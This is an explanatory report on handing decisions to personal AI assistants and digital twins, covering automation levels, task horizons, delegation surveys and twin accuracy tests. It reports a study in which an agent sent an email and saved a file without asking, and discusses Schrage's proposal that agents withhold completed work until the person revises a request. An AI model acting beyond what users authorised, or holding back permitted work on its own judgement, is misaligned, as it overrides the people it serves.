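# Delegating decisions to personal AI assistants and digital twins: understandable procedures, explanations and handing control back

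## What it means to let software decide for you

Delegating a decision to software means letting a program make a choice and act on it for a person without waiting for their agreement. Spam filters have done this in a small way for decades. Systems built on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text that can also operate other software, have extended it to errands that people used to do themselves or give to a human assistant. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, lists errands such as filling in a US income tax form, hunting for an apartment and dealing with an appointment at the motor vehicle office. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of software that does office and professional work, describes Claude Duet, an experimental service from October 2026. The service checks a user's connected applications,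 continues delegated tasks while the user is away, and sends a notice when the work is finished or needs a decision.

Much of what people call delegation is only advice or a request for approval. Suppose that at noon an airline cancels a traveller's flight from Lisbon to Boston that evening. Her software might go through the remaining flights and recommend the one at seven the next morning. That is advice, and she can ignore it. Or the software might pick the flight, fill in the booking and put a prompt on her phone to allow or refuse this one action. That is a request for approval. She still decides, but only about the option the software chose. In a delegated decision, the software books the morning flight, pays the fare difference of 140 euros and writes to the colleague who was going to collect her at the airport. She finds out when she next looks at her phone.

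A quick way to tell these cases apart is to ask what happens if she does nothing. Advice and approval prompts both leave her without a seat. Only the delegated decision turns her silence into a purchase. It also reaches the colleague, who is a third party: someone other than the user whom the decision affects, or who has to deal with the assistant. He now has a message in her name that she has never read. (The border is less clean in practice, since a person who taps "yes" on every prompt without looking has delegated in all but name.)

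### Assistants, twins and avatars

A personal AI assistant is software that acts for one person across tasks, using that person's accounts, data and instructions. When it books travel, for example, it works from preferences the traveller has told it or shown it, such as aisle seats, no overnight connections and nothing above 200 euros without asking. A digital twin, as used here, is a model of a particular person, built from their records or answers and meant to respond or decide as they would. The claim behind a twin is much stronger. If the traveller has never said whether she would rather miss a morning meeting or sit up all night in Frankfurt, an assistant has no instruction to follow and should probably ask, while a twin is supposed to make the choice she would make.

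Xu and colleagues make the same distinction with an office example. A manager who wants software to gather the inputs for a recurring report and chase late ones before the deadline needs an assistant. If she also wants a recommendation that weighs new evidence the way a particular trusted analyst would, she needs a twin of that analyst. Two competent analysts can read the same records and recommend different forecasts because they weigh uncertainty differently. A twin of one analyst has failed if it produces the other's forecast, however good that forecast is, and a faithful twin will repeat its analyst's mistakes. Testing is needed to establish how closely existing twins match the people they represent.

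Engineers also use "digital twin" to mean a computer model of a physical object, such as a jet engine or a production line, that sensor readings keep up to date. Video and voice avatars cause more confusion, because the press often calls them twins too, but an avatar copies how someone looks and sounds. A marketing executive at the storage company Wasabi used hers to address the Tokyo sales team in Japanese, which required no model of her judgement. A system can combine an avatar with a model of someone's judgement, though the avatar does not affect whether the system can decide as that person would. Mary Hamilton, who leads Accenture's network of innovation centres, sat for a full 3D scan and was filmed idling for about 15 seconds, and her company also fed the system case studies and trained it on how she approaches questions.

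### Levels of automation

The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of design guidance from the US aviation regulator, defines automation as a device or system independently doing what a human used to do. This covers many arrangements, and people were trying to classify them long before language models. The best-known attempt is a ten-point scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978, in a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles. The table describes the scale in plain words and lists the kinds of help from the flight example beside it.

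| Level | What the software does | In the flight example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | None |
| 2 | Lists the possible options | Advice |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | Advice |
| 4 | Recommends one | Advice |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | Approved action |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Delegated decision |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Delegated decision |
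| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | Delegated decision |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it "decides" to | Delegated decision |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Delegated decision |

The scale is useful, and the line between levels 5 and 6 matters most for delegation because silence begins to count as consent at level 6. But a single number combines several separate facts. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level. A traveller might let software watch the airline's announcements and compare fares without supervision, choose the flight herself, and leave the payment to the software. No row of the table describes that arrangement, since levels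 2 to 4 leave open who carries out the choice. Averaging the levels across stages would not show that the decision was the only stage she kept.

The levels describe a person's power to stop the software just as poorly. Level 7 can leave her with more control than level 6, even though level 6 looks safer because she can object before the software acts. A traveller who is asleep cannot use a ten-minute veto, but if she can cancel a level-7 booking free of charge until the next evening, she stays in control for a whole day. The levels are based on when the software informs her, not on whether she can still undo its decision. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected.

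Xu and colleagues argue that in office work, collecting a missing figure, recommending a conclusion, approving its release and accepting a new commitment involve different decision rights. A usable description of an assistant therefore states who proposes, who decides, who acts and who can stop it for each decision.

### The argument over delegation in the 1990s

Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at the MIT Media Lab, did much to develop the idea of a personal software delegate. The dominant way of using a computer was, and mostly still is, direct manipulation, in which the user points at visible objects, acts on them and sees the result at once. In a 1994 article that Elon University includes in a collection of predictions, Maes complained that this style obliges the user to start every task and monitor every event. She proposed "interface agents", programs that would learn a user's habits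 and take over part of the work. A year later, MIT News reported that she expected people to control their computers more loosely and delegate many tasks to various agents.

Ben Shneiderman, who had coined the term direct manipulation in 1982, thought this was a mistake. He and Maes debated it at two conferences in 1997, and *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) printed the exchange. Maes compared her agents to a travel agent who buys a ticket based on what he knows about a client's preferences. She argued that people have to delegate once their workload grows beyond a certain point, and that they do so all the time without shame. She said she would not repair her own car even if it had a perfect interface for doing so. One of her group's systems, Kasbah, already looked a lot like the assistants of 2026. A user could tell it to sell a second-hand CD, ask 12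 dollars at first, go no lower than 9, take up to two months and hold out on price until near the end. It would then negotiate with other people's agents within those limits. Such limits amount to a small mandate, a standing statement of what an assistant may do.

Shneiderman argued that people will take responsibility for what a computer does if they can understand the display, predict the result and feel in control, and that talk of intelligent agents encouraged them to blame the machine. He gave the example of one of his displays, which plotted the records of 4,700 young offenders. Users noticed odd lines that turned out to be a single day's drug arrests, and he doubted that anyone could have programmed an agent to look for such a pattern. He also cited cockpits and nuclear control rooms, where operators who are unsure what the automation will do tend to switch it off in an emergency,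 even when it might have helped.

Maes and Shneiderman ended closer together than they began. Maes granted that agents need a good ordinary interface beside them, that users must be able to bypass them, and that the hard problem was to give people understanding and control. Shneiderman conceded "half a point", that adaptive programs could work out of sight as long as the part the user sees stays predictable. They did not settle how serious an agent's errors may be. When an audience member raised medical systems and cockpits, Maes replied that she had deliberately worked on problems where mistakes do little harm, such as a badly chosen web page. That was a fair answer in 1997, but it does not cover an assistant that files a tax return, so Shneiderman's worry about responsibility still needs an answer in the cases that matter most now.

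### What twins are doing in 2026

Most of the digital twins in the news answer questions but don't make decisions. Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the stablecoin company Circle, built his from podcast interviews, public writing and internal messages. According to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026), he first used it for drafting and then opened it to his more than 1,000 employees, who can test ideas on it before bringing them to him. Nothing in the account suggests that it can approve a budget or a hire. It may still have some of the effect of a decision if an employee drops a proposal after getting an unenthusiastic response from the double. The same goes for the twin of Sam Sidhu of Customers Bank, which spoke in front of investors when it assisted with part of the bank's earnings call for the first quarter of 2026.

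People do not always accept a digital double in place of the person. Lou Shipley, a senior lecturer at Harvard Business School who teaches more than 500 students a year, offered students meetings with his double and found that they "actually want to meet me".

The examples for ordinary employees are less substantial, and closer to a knowledge base than to a deputy. Sensay, an early start-up, plans to build AI versions of departing staff so that their firm can keep consulting them. As described, such a twin would answer questions and leave decisions to the remaining colleagues. It would also stay in use after the employee leaves, which raises the question of who owns it.

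Job candidates may get twins too. *Your next job candidate might send an AI twin* (Stoller, 2026) describes TwinCafe, a platform launched by Ashutosh Garg, chief executive of the recruitment software company Eightfold AI. A candidate uploads a résumé, a LinkedIn profile and work samples, and gets a link to a twin that recruiters can question about old jobs or gaps in employment. The candidate's twin only answers questions, but Garg also imagines recruiters sending their own agents to ask them, so that a firm could interview every applicant instead of five. If those agents also chose who goes through, the employer would be delegating a decision about a third party, the candidate. Garg is a vendor making predictions about his own product, and Stoller reports no results from its use.

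The clearest exception is the twin of Mark Thomas, president of the IT governance firm Escoute Consulting. In IT Brew's *So you want to make a digital twin of your IT leader*, Thomas describes giving twins access, decision rights and escalation procedures. A decision that exceeds a set threshold or falls outside the twin's authority has to go to a human. Such an escalation is a handback, a return of control started by the software rather than by the person, which would be a takeover. It took Thomas five weeks to build the guardrails for his own twin. He doesn't give the threshold or say how often the twin escalates, so we can't tell from his account alone whether the design works. Thomas himself does not think twins are ready to deal directly with clients and employees.

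### How long a task the software can finish

How much of the software's work a person can watch depends partly on how long it runs between check-ins. The usual measure is the 50% time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model is expected to complete half the time. METR runs the model on over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve of success against human working time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16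 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

Newer figures are higher. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next round of evaluations in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of these tasks doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This account is second-hand, but it fits the earlier trend.

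This does not mean that an assistant can run someone's affairs for a week. The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, and METR states that it is not the time a system can act alone. The test tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, whereas most real work depends on other people and on background that a newcomer would lack. "Half the time" is also an average across tasks, and the odds on a single task can be very different. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it succeeded every time on roughly a third and failed every time on another third. A person delegating a task would want to know beforehand which group it belongs to.

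The gap is widest on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. Figures from inside a company are also more modest than the headline time horizon. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a human two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing certain kinds of code.

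Speed makes agents harder to supervise. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. If an agent is four times faster, it finishes a task that would take a person twelve hours in three, and anyone following every step must read at four times the pace at which she would have worked. Everyday errands are shorter but still take a long time to watch. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task in simulation. Few travellers will watch software click through a booking site for 40 minutes, so most of their control has to come from what they agree to hand over and from the points at which the software must stop and ask.

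## Choosing which decisions to hand over

Delegating by kind of decision works better than delegating by area of life, such as handing over travel and email but keeping health and work. Each area mixes very different decisions: email covers both confirming a dentist's appointment and giving notice on a flat, and health covers both a reminder to take a pill and a change in the dose. A kind of decision can be described narrowly enough that most instances have similar consequences. "Rebook a cancelled flight" is about the right size.

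### Five questions about each kind of decision

A person choosing which decisions to hand over can start by estimating how much harm an error would do, and to whom. The harm may be lost money or time, poorer health or embarrassment, and some of it may fall on a third party. A rough estimate is enough at this stage, although a formula helps later in setting the point at which the assistant must ask the user.

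The next consideration is whether someone can undo the decision, for how long and at what cost. A refundable ticket is easy to cancel, but a message can't be taken back once someone has read it, even if a correction follows.

It also matters whether the person would recognise an error, which takes more than knowing what the software did. The traveller stranded in Lisbon can see at once that her software booked the wrong day, but she can't tell whether it paid 30 euros too much, because she never sees the fares it rejected. A right to cancel within 24 hours is little use if nobody notices the mistake for a week.

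The more a decision depends on the user's personal values, the more information the software needs about her. It can find the cheaper of two identical seats without that information, but only she can say how much a night's sleep is worth to her.

Finally, making the decision may be worth something in itself. Some people enjoy planning a trip, and making a decision regularly keeps up the skill of making it. Other people sometimes care who decided, as with a condolence letter, which loses most of its point if software chose to send it.

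Adding up the answers as points would be a mistake, because a good answer to one question does not make up for a bad answer to another. A wrong dose of medicine is just as dangerous when choosing it involves few personal values. It is better to take the questions in a different order. First, a person should keep any decision worth making herself, however good the software is. She can hand over other decisions if she would notice an error in time to undo it easily, and use the mistakes to learn where to set limits. If she would not notice in time or could not easily undo the error, the choice depends on how much harm the error would do. She can still hand over trivial decisions, but she should keep serious ones and delegate only the work that supports them. Where personal values matter a lot, she also has to tell the software more before it starts, or have it ask her.

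For four typical cases, the answers look roughly like this:

| Question | Rebooking a cancelled flight | Answering a landlord | Changing a medicine dose | Appraising an employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does an error cost? | Usually a fare difference or a lost day | Anything from nothing to a deposit | Possibly serious illness | The employee's pay, promotion or job |
| Can someone undo it? | Often, if the fare is refundable | Hardly, once the landlord has read it | The dose can go back, but the harm may remain | On paper, though the employee will remember it |
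| Would the person notice? | Yes, on reading the booking | Wrong facts, yes; legal effects, often not | Often not, since symptoms may have other causes | Rarely, since no later event proves a rating wrong |
| Do personal values matter? | Somewhat: price, sleep, missed meetings | Somewhat: how much a quarrel is worth | Somewhat: side effects against benefits | A great deal |
| Is deciding worth something? | Not to most travellers | Little, unless the relationship matters | Some: the patient understands the treatment | A lot, to manager and employee alike |
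| Sensible starting point | Delegate within a price limit | Delegate routine replies, approve commitments | Leave to patient and prescriber, delegate reminders | Keep the rating, delegate the record-gathering |

Letters to a landlord show why a kind of decision sometimes has to be narrower than it first looks. A reply that lets a plumber in on Thursday is about as harmless as a rebooked flight. A reply that accepts a rent increase, or admits to having damaged the floor, can cost hundreds of euros, and the tenant may not realise that a friendly sentence had legal weight. She can delegate plumber visits and insist on approving anything that concedes a fact or commits money. (People may also be readier to let software shade the truth for them than to do it themselves, which the assistant's written limits have to deal with.)

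The main risk in handing over decisions about medication is that the patient may not recognise a mistake. A patient whose blood pressure has fallen too far may blame the dizziness on a bad night. Automated insulin systems adjust doses without the patient's approval, but they measure glucose every few minutes and work within settings agreed by a clinician. A general assistant using last night's readings from a home monitor has neither safeguard.

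The appraisal is a poor candidate for delegation on nearly every question. An error harms the employee, and the manager may never discover it. Software can still list the year's projects and remind the manager of good work from February that she has forgotten.

All of these are starting points. A traveller on her way to a funeral would put a much higher cost on a wrong flight.

### Gains and losses in a real market

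Few good measurements exist of what people gain by delegating personal decisions. The closest thing to a field test is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a week-long second-hand market among 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco. Claude, Anthropic's language model, interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Software agents, each with 100 dollars to spend, then posted the goods, haggled with one another and closed deals. The employees could not step in. Afterwards they exchanged the actual goods in person.

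The agents made 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars, and the average employee took part in five or six of them after one short interview. Participants rated the deals as fair, and 46% said they would pay for such a service, though one ended up buying the same snowboard he already owned. This is some evidence of a benefit, but Anthropic did not run a market in which people bargained for themselves, so we can't say whether the agents got better prices or how much time they saved. The participants were also volunteers from an AI company.

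Anthropic measured the losses more carefully by running four versions of the market at once, without telling participants how they differed. In two, everyone's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. For the same item, an Opus seller got 2.68 dollars more on average and an Opus buyer paid 2.45 dollars less. The mean price was 20.05 dollars, so a weaker agent cost its user roughly an eighth of the price, whether buying or selling. The same buyer paid 65 dollars for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and 38 dollars when Haiku did. Opus users also completed about two more deals each.

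The participants did not notice the difference. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair, they rated Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance.

Nobody lost real money, because every agent ran on Opus in the only market that led to real exchanges. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its larger model is worth having. But *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also found that consumers with weaker models could end up systematically worse off when their agents negotiated with businesses' agents.

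Price negotiation is therefore riskier to delegate than it looks. A buyer can tell that her agent bought the wrong thing, but she needs a price from somewhere else to know that it overpaid. Telling the agent to bargain aggressively doesn't seem to help. In Anthropic's market, buyers who did this did not pay less. Sellers who did it got about 6 dollars more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set. Someone who delegates purchases is probably better off setting a maximum price and comparing a few results with recent sales than telling the agent to bargain hard.

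### What people say they would hand over

Lubars and Tan (2019) studied this question well before language models could carry out everyday tasks. In *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, they asked American crowd workers how motivating, difficult and risky each of 100 tasks was, how far they trusted a machine with it, and how much control they would give up. On average, people did not prefer full automation for any of the tasks. Trust was the factor most closely associated with willingness to delegate, while risk showed no clear link. These findings are tentative because each version of the survey collected only about five answers per task. People also disagreed strongly about some tasks, including cleaning the house and breaking up with a romantic partner.

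In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked similar questions about agents that can finish a task by themselves. Between April and July 2026, they surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. They wrote 45 scenarios, five for each of nine areas of life, and each person rated one randomly chosen scenario from every area, for a total of 2,601 evaluations. The main question was how much of the task people would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire task).

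Only 15.0% of the answers were for full automation and 16.0% for none, with the rest in between. Travel had the highest average, at 2.40, followed by communication at 2.37. Workplace tasks averaged 1.96, medicine and physical health 1.95, and mental health 1.51. Personal finance was in the middle at 2.07, but opinions were divided, with 17.0% wanting to hand over everything and 18.7% nothing.

This order roughly fits the four cases in the table, with travel and letters ahead of medicine and appraisals. The fit is only rough because the nearest health scenario was about keeping track of medicines and whether one has taken them, the nearest workplace scenario was about drafting performance reviews and pay requests, and neither involved handing over the decision itself. Wheeler and colleagues don't compare single scenarios, because on average fewer than 60 people saw each one.

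The survey also shows why preferences can't replace the five questions. With other factors held constant, people who trusted the AI one point more on a five-point scale wanted 0.47 points more automation. A two-point difference in trust was therefore associated with about as large a change as the gap between travel and mental health. Each point of worry that life would become less fulfilling was associated with wanting 0.08 points less automation. Effects on the wellbeing of other people made no detectable difference. People who trust a system too much will presumably hand over too much, and a manager's willingness to delegate appraisals is weak evidence of whether her employees are safe.

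Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people want "bounded autonomy", in which software does much of the work and the person keeps final authority. Their data are better evidence that people want to share the work than that they want to keep final authority. Respondents trusted a human-AI team (3.43 out of 5) more than an AI agent alone (3.02), but barely more than a human worker alone (3.41). Those who wanted at least some AI also described in their own words how it should do the task. They asked for help or collaboration in 66.2% of the usable answers and for the AI to do the task itself in 48.0%, with some answers including both requests. They mentioned approval, review or any other form of oversight in only 8.8%, and asked for sources, reasons or proof that the software had done the job in 3.3%.

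People may still care about control. The question did not mention oversight, and someone who describes how she wants her flights booked may assume she can say no. Respondents also gave a middling 2.65 out of 5 when asked how far the AI should lead a team. But Wheeler and colleagues never asked everyone directly who should make the final decision, so the claim about authority rests largely on remarks that a small minority volunteered.

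The sample was also favourable to AI, with 61.9% reporting a positive or very positive attitude and more than half using language models at least daily. By contrast, a 2025 Pew survey that Wheeler and colleagues cite found half of US adults more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The wider public would probably hand over less, at least when answering a survey.

### Regret after the email has gone

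People who have just watched an agent act are more emphatic about approval. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can work with files and send messages. It did five tasks for each student:

- finding a payment deadline in a folder of documents
- writing and sending an email to a professor
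- comparing three internship offers
- planning a two-day schedule
- checking which version of an assignment was ready to submit

After each task the students rated, from 1 to 5, how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting. Trust was 3.10 for the email and between 3.80 and 3.95 for the other tasks. The wish to be asked first was 4.65 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the others. All 20 students remarked that the agent had sent the email without asking, although most thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", dissatisfaction with an agent that did competent work but went further than the person would have authorised. Eight students had a milder form of it with the schedule, when they discovered that the agent had also saved a file in their folder.

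"Unauthorised" is a little strong, because the task was to have the email sent, and one student admitted telling the agent to send it. The students wanted to preview the email first. The email task also had the lowest success rating of the five, 3.70 compared with at least 4.30 for the others, so weaker output may explain part of their discomfort.

Pochampally and colleagues stress that the assignment check, which they had classed as the highest-stakes task, caused no such reaction. They suggest that people object more to actions that are irreversible and visible to others than to high stakes as such. That is plausible, but the agent only gave advice on the assignment, identifying the right file and leaving the student to submit it, whereas with the email it acted. The researchers acknowledge that their design cannot separate these explanations.

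Even so, it seems wise to treat any message to a third party as hard to undo, including unimportant ones. A tenant might preview every letter to her landlord at first, then stop previewing the ones about plumbers after a month without corrections. A single session in which twenty students used a test email account can't show whether people would still want to approve messages once the novelty wore off.

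### The autonomy objection

Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) argue in *Autonomy by Design* that people can get help with their decisions and still lose autonomy, the ability to decide and act on values that are their own. The criteria used so far, that a delegated decision turns out well and the person accepts it, do not cover this loss. It can be limited to one domain, as when a doctor becomes less independent in diagnosis but not in other areas. Autonomy in this sense requires competence, which includes the ability to judge well in the domain, and authenticity, which means that the values behind the judgement are the person's own.

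Competence suffers immediately if people can't tell when the software is failing. A radiologist running an MRI scan can see when a patient has not held their breath, and knows the image will be poor. Most AI systems give no comparable sign, so their users have to rely on a general impression of reliability, and they accept some wrong outputs and reject some right ones. Buijsman and colleagues count this as a loss of autonomy as well as accuracy, because people can no longer track whether their decisions serve their own goals.

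People can also lose skills they stop using. Buijsman and colleagues cite financial professionals who reported knowing less about their customers, and about how to do tasks unaided, as they relied more on AI. Auditors who had worked mainly with support software did worse at audit tasks than others with similar experience. In a peer-review exercise, students gave good feedback with AI prompts, then wrote shorter, more generic comments when the prompts stopped. This evidence is not conclusive because some of it is self-reported, much of it concerns older systems, and the peer-review study did not look at long-term effects, as Buijsman and colleagues say.

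Authenticity is a subtler worry. Buijsman and colleagues accept that values change, but they think people must be able to notice a change to judge whether it fits who they are. They cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote posts about social media with help from a language model deliberately biased for or against it. The writers leaned towards the model's view in their posts and in the opinions they gave afterwards. Only 30% detected the bias when it contradicted their existing opinion, and 10% when it agreed with it. In another experiment, people who had classified medical images with biased assistance went on making the same errors without it. Buijsman and colleagues think such shifts are harder to repair than lost skills, which people can practise again. Someone whose values have shifted would use the new values to judge whether anything is wrong.

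This evidence all concerns software that advises while a person decides. Full delegation probably makes the competence problem worse, since a traveller whose software rebooks every flight gets no practice and sees few of the software's failures. The evidence on authenticity is harder to apply to full delegation, because the writers picked up opinions while writing with a model, and someone who delegates a choice may never see the arguments for it. She might still get used to the results and come to think of herself as a person who always takes the early flight, but neither experiment tested that.

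The usual reply is that delegating minor choices frees people for the ones they care about. Buijsman and colleagues accept much of this. They don't regret the decline of mental arithmetic, and they allow that a programmer who can no longer write code alone may have lost nothing important if she writes better code with help. Their reasoning matches Maes's argument about car repair, that leaving the gearbox to a mechanic doesn't make anyone less self-governing.

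But the reply depends on people spending the freed time on decisions they care about, which none of the studies above measured. Some of that time goes into supervision. Schrage (2026), in *Whose Ally Is ‘Your’ Agent?*, borrows the phrase "orchestration tax" from Google's Addy Osmani to describe how launching more agents takes little effort, but a person still has to review what they produce.

The reply also assumes that people learn nothing from making minor choices. Buijsman and colleagues point out that mental arithmetic still matters for learners because it makes them better with numbers in general, and that writing code teaches people what they need to know to judge code. Similarly, a manager who has never gathered the evidence for an appraisal may be unable to tell whether software has gathered it fairly. The reply is therefore convincing for rebooking flights but much weaker for appraisals.

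When a skill is worth keeping, Buijsman and colleagues suggest sometimes doing the task unaided, or giving the person and the software separate work. They cite a 2023 Swedish breast-screening study in which one radiologist and one AI system examined the scans independently, and either could send a patient for further tests. Compared with the standard two radiologists, this saved work and improved detection, and the radiologist kept reading scans as before. A manager could do something similar by writing down her rating of an employee before she looks at the software's summary of the employee's year.

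### Agents that sometimes step back

Michael Schrage, a lecturer at the MIT Sloan School of Management, adds that the person who delegates sometimes has conflicting wishes, which the five questions don't address. He builds on the economist Thomas Schelling, who in 1978 described self-control as a contest between a person's present and future selves. Schrage's example is a finance chief who works through seventeen recommendations from her agents after midnight, before an earnings call. She wants to meet her priorities for the quarter but also wants to go to bed, and an agent that simply follows her latest instruction serves the second wish. If she changes one recommendation and accepts the other sixteen, she defers to the software 94% of the time. Schrage concedes that an expert with a well-tuned agent could have the same rate as a tired person who has stopped reading.

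Schrage argues that an agent should sometimes step back instead of obeying. Suppose a finance chief has told her agent to flag any supplier renewal over 5% before accepting it, and at eleven one night she tells it to accept one anyway. In Schrage's design, the agent records the conflict between her rule and her instruction and shows it to her, without complying or refusing.

Schrage proposes "Reflective Escrow" for delegated work that deserves more thought. The agent finishes the task but withholds the result until the person revises the request by changing an assumption, a constraint, a criterion of success or a trade-off, not just the wording. Schrage intends this only for consequential conflicts, and most actions would go straight through. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, in its summary of his paper, describes the aim as knowing when an agent should act, ask, defer or deliberately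 slow the person down.

Schrage gives the morning's rule more authority than the evening's instruction if the person made the rule after reflection, away from temptation, and was willing to have it judged by results. He does not claim that one self is wiser than another. Favouring the earlier rule is reasonable for a renewal that can wait until morning, but it would serve the traveller badly, because she might lose the last seat to Boston while composing a better request. Software may also be unable to tell a tired finance chief from one who has just learned that the supplier is about to cut off service. And a tired person can change one constraint at random to get her result released.

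The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy calls the approach theoretical and says it is not for every organisation, so its benefits are unproven. Still, Schrage's point about timing applies to choosing what to delegate. Someone who chooses at midnight, with the queue open, will probably hand over the most tiresome decisions first, so an appraisal would go before a flight rebooking.

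## Testing whether the assistant or twin decides as you would

Once a person has chosen which kind of decision to delegate, she still needs evidence that the software will decide as she would. She can test an assistant or a digital twin in the same basic way. She takes decisions she has already made, gives the software the information she had at the time but not her answers, and counts how often its choice matches hers. The count is easy to misread, mostly because many other people would have made the same choices.

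### Building a twin

Most current twins are ordinary language models with a long description of one person in the prompt. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built them for 1,052 US adults. An automated voice interviewer asked each participant 99 scripted questions about their life and views, plus about 80 follow-up questions. The two-hour interview produced a transcript with some 6,500 words from the participant, who then filled in questionnaires and played games for money. To get a twin's answer to a new question, the researchers gave this material to an unmodified model in a prompt and told it to imitate the person.

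The main alternative to prompting is fine-tuning, which changes the model through further training. Park and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller model on other participants' interviews and answers. It did slightly better than the prompted twins, but training it required many people's answers to the same questions it would be asked.

Someone building a twin for delegation could use emails, calendar entries and past decisions in the same way. Relevance seems to matter more than volume. When Park and colleagues removed 80% of each interview, the share of survey answers the twins matched fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, predicted personality about as well from only the answers most closely related to each trait as from a person's whole record. For a twin that will decide on supplier renewals, fifty past renewals with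 the reasons for each would probably help more than a life story.

The test cases have to stay out of the material used to build the twin. Park and colleagues removed 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview, since a twin could simply look up the answers. It may still infer an answer, as when a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. With personal records, the simplest precaution is to split by date, for example by building the twin from records through June and testing it on July's decisions.

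### Three ways to measure a match

Suppose 100 employees each say whether they would approve ten kinds of expense, such as a taxi home after a late shift or a first-class train ticket. For each expense, 90 employees give the same answer, and the majority approves five and refuses five. A program that always gives the majority answer contains no information about any individual. The table shows how this program would score on three measures that reports of twin accuracy often fail to distinguish. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship.

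| Measure | What it compares | Score of the majority program |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers matched | Each answer with the person's own | 90% |
| Correlation across questions, for one person | Whether the program says yes and no to the same expenses as she does | 0.82 for someone who departs from the majority once |
| Correlation across people, for one question | Whether the program separates those who approve an expense from those who refuse it | None, since it gives everyone the same answer |

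The correlation across questions is high because the questions differ so much. Almost everyone approves the taxi and refuses the first-class ticket, so any program with some common sense will follow the same pattern. Only the correlation across people shows whether a twin captures what distinguishes one employee from another.

A person testing her own twin can't calculate that correlation, because it takes many people and their twins. She can test for the same thing by comparing how well the twin predicts her decisions with how well a guess about a typical colleague would.

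### How well existing twins do

The first large test, by Park and colleagues, reported in its 2024 version that twins matched participants' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes, 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. Part of that accuracy requires no knowledge of the individual. In the current version, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, participants repeated 79.5% of their answers after two weeks, and giving everyone the sample's most common answer would have matched 59.3%, which is 75% of the participants' own consistency.

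Still, the twins captured something about individuals. Those built from both interviews and surveys matched 72.8% of answers, which closes two-thirds of the gap between always guessing the most common answer and retesting the same people. Twins built only from demographic facts, such as age, gender and race, matched 60.4%.

The advantage disappeared in games where participants could win real money through decisions such as how much to share with or entrust to someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-informed twins' predictions differed from people's choices by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and when participants were retested, their own choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. The twins' choices were closer to those of someone who maximises earnings. This is a bad sign for delegation, which is about what people do with their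 money and time more than what they say in surveys. Three of the authors co-founded Simile, which develops such simulations, though they collected the data before founding it.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested twins on less familiar tasks. They invited people from a public dataset, who had already answered more than 500 questions, to take part in 19 new studies. They then compared these people with their twins on 164 outcomes registered in advance, such as willingness to share a news article or apply for a job. Accuracy here measures how close the twin's answer is to the person's, so a twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answers 5 scores 0.83.

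| What the model received | Average accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| The full personal record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographic facts only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

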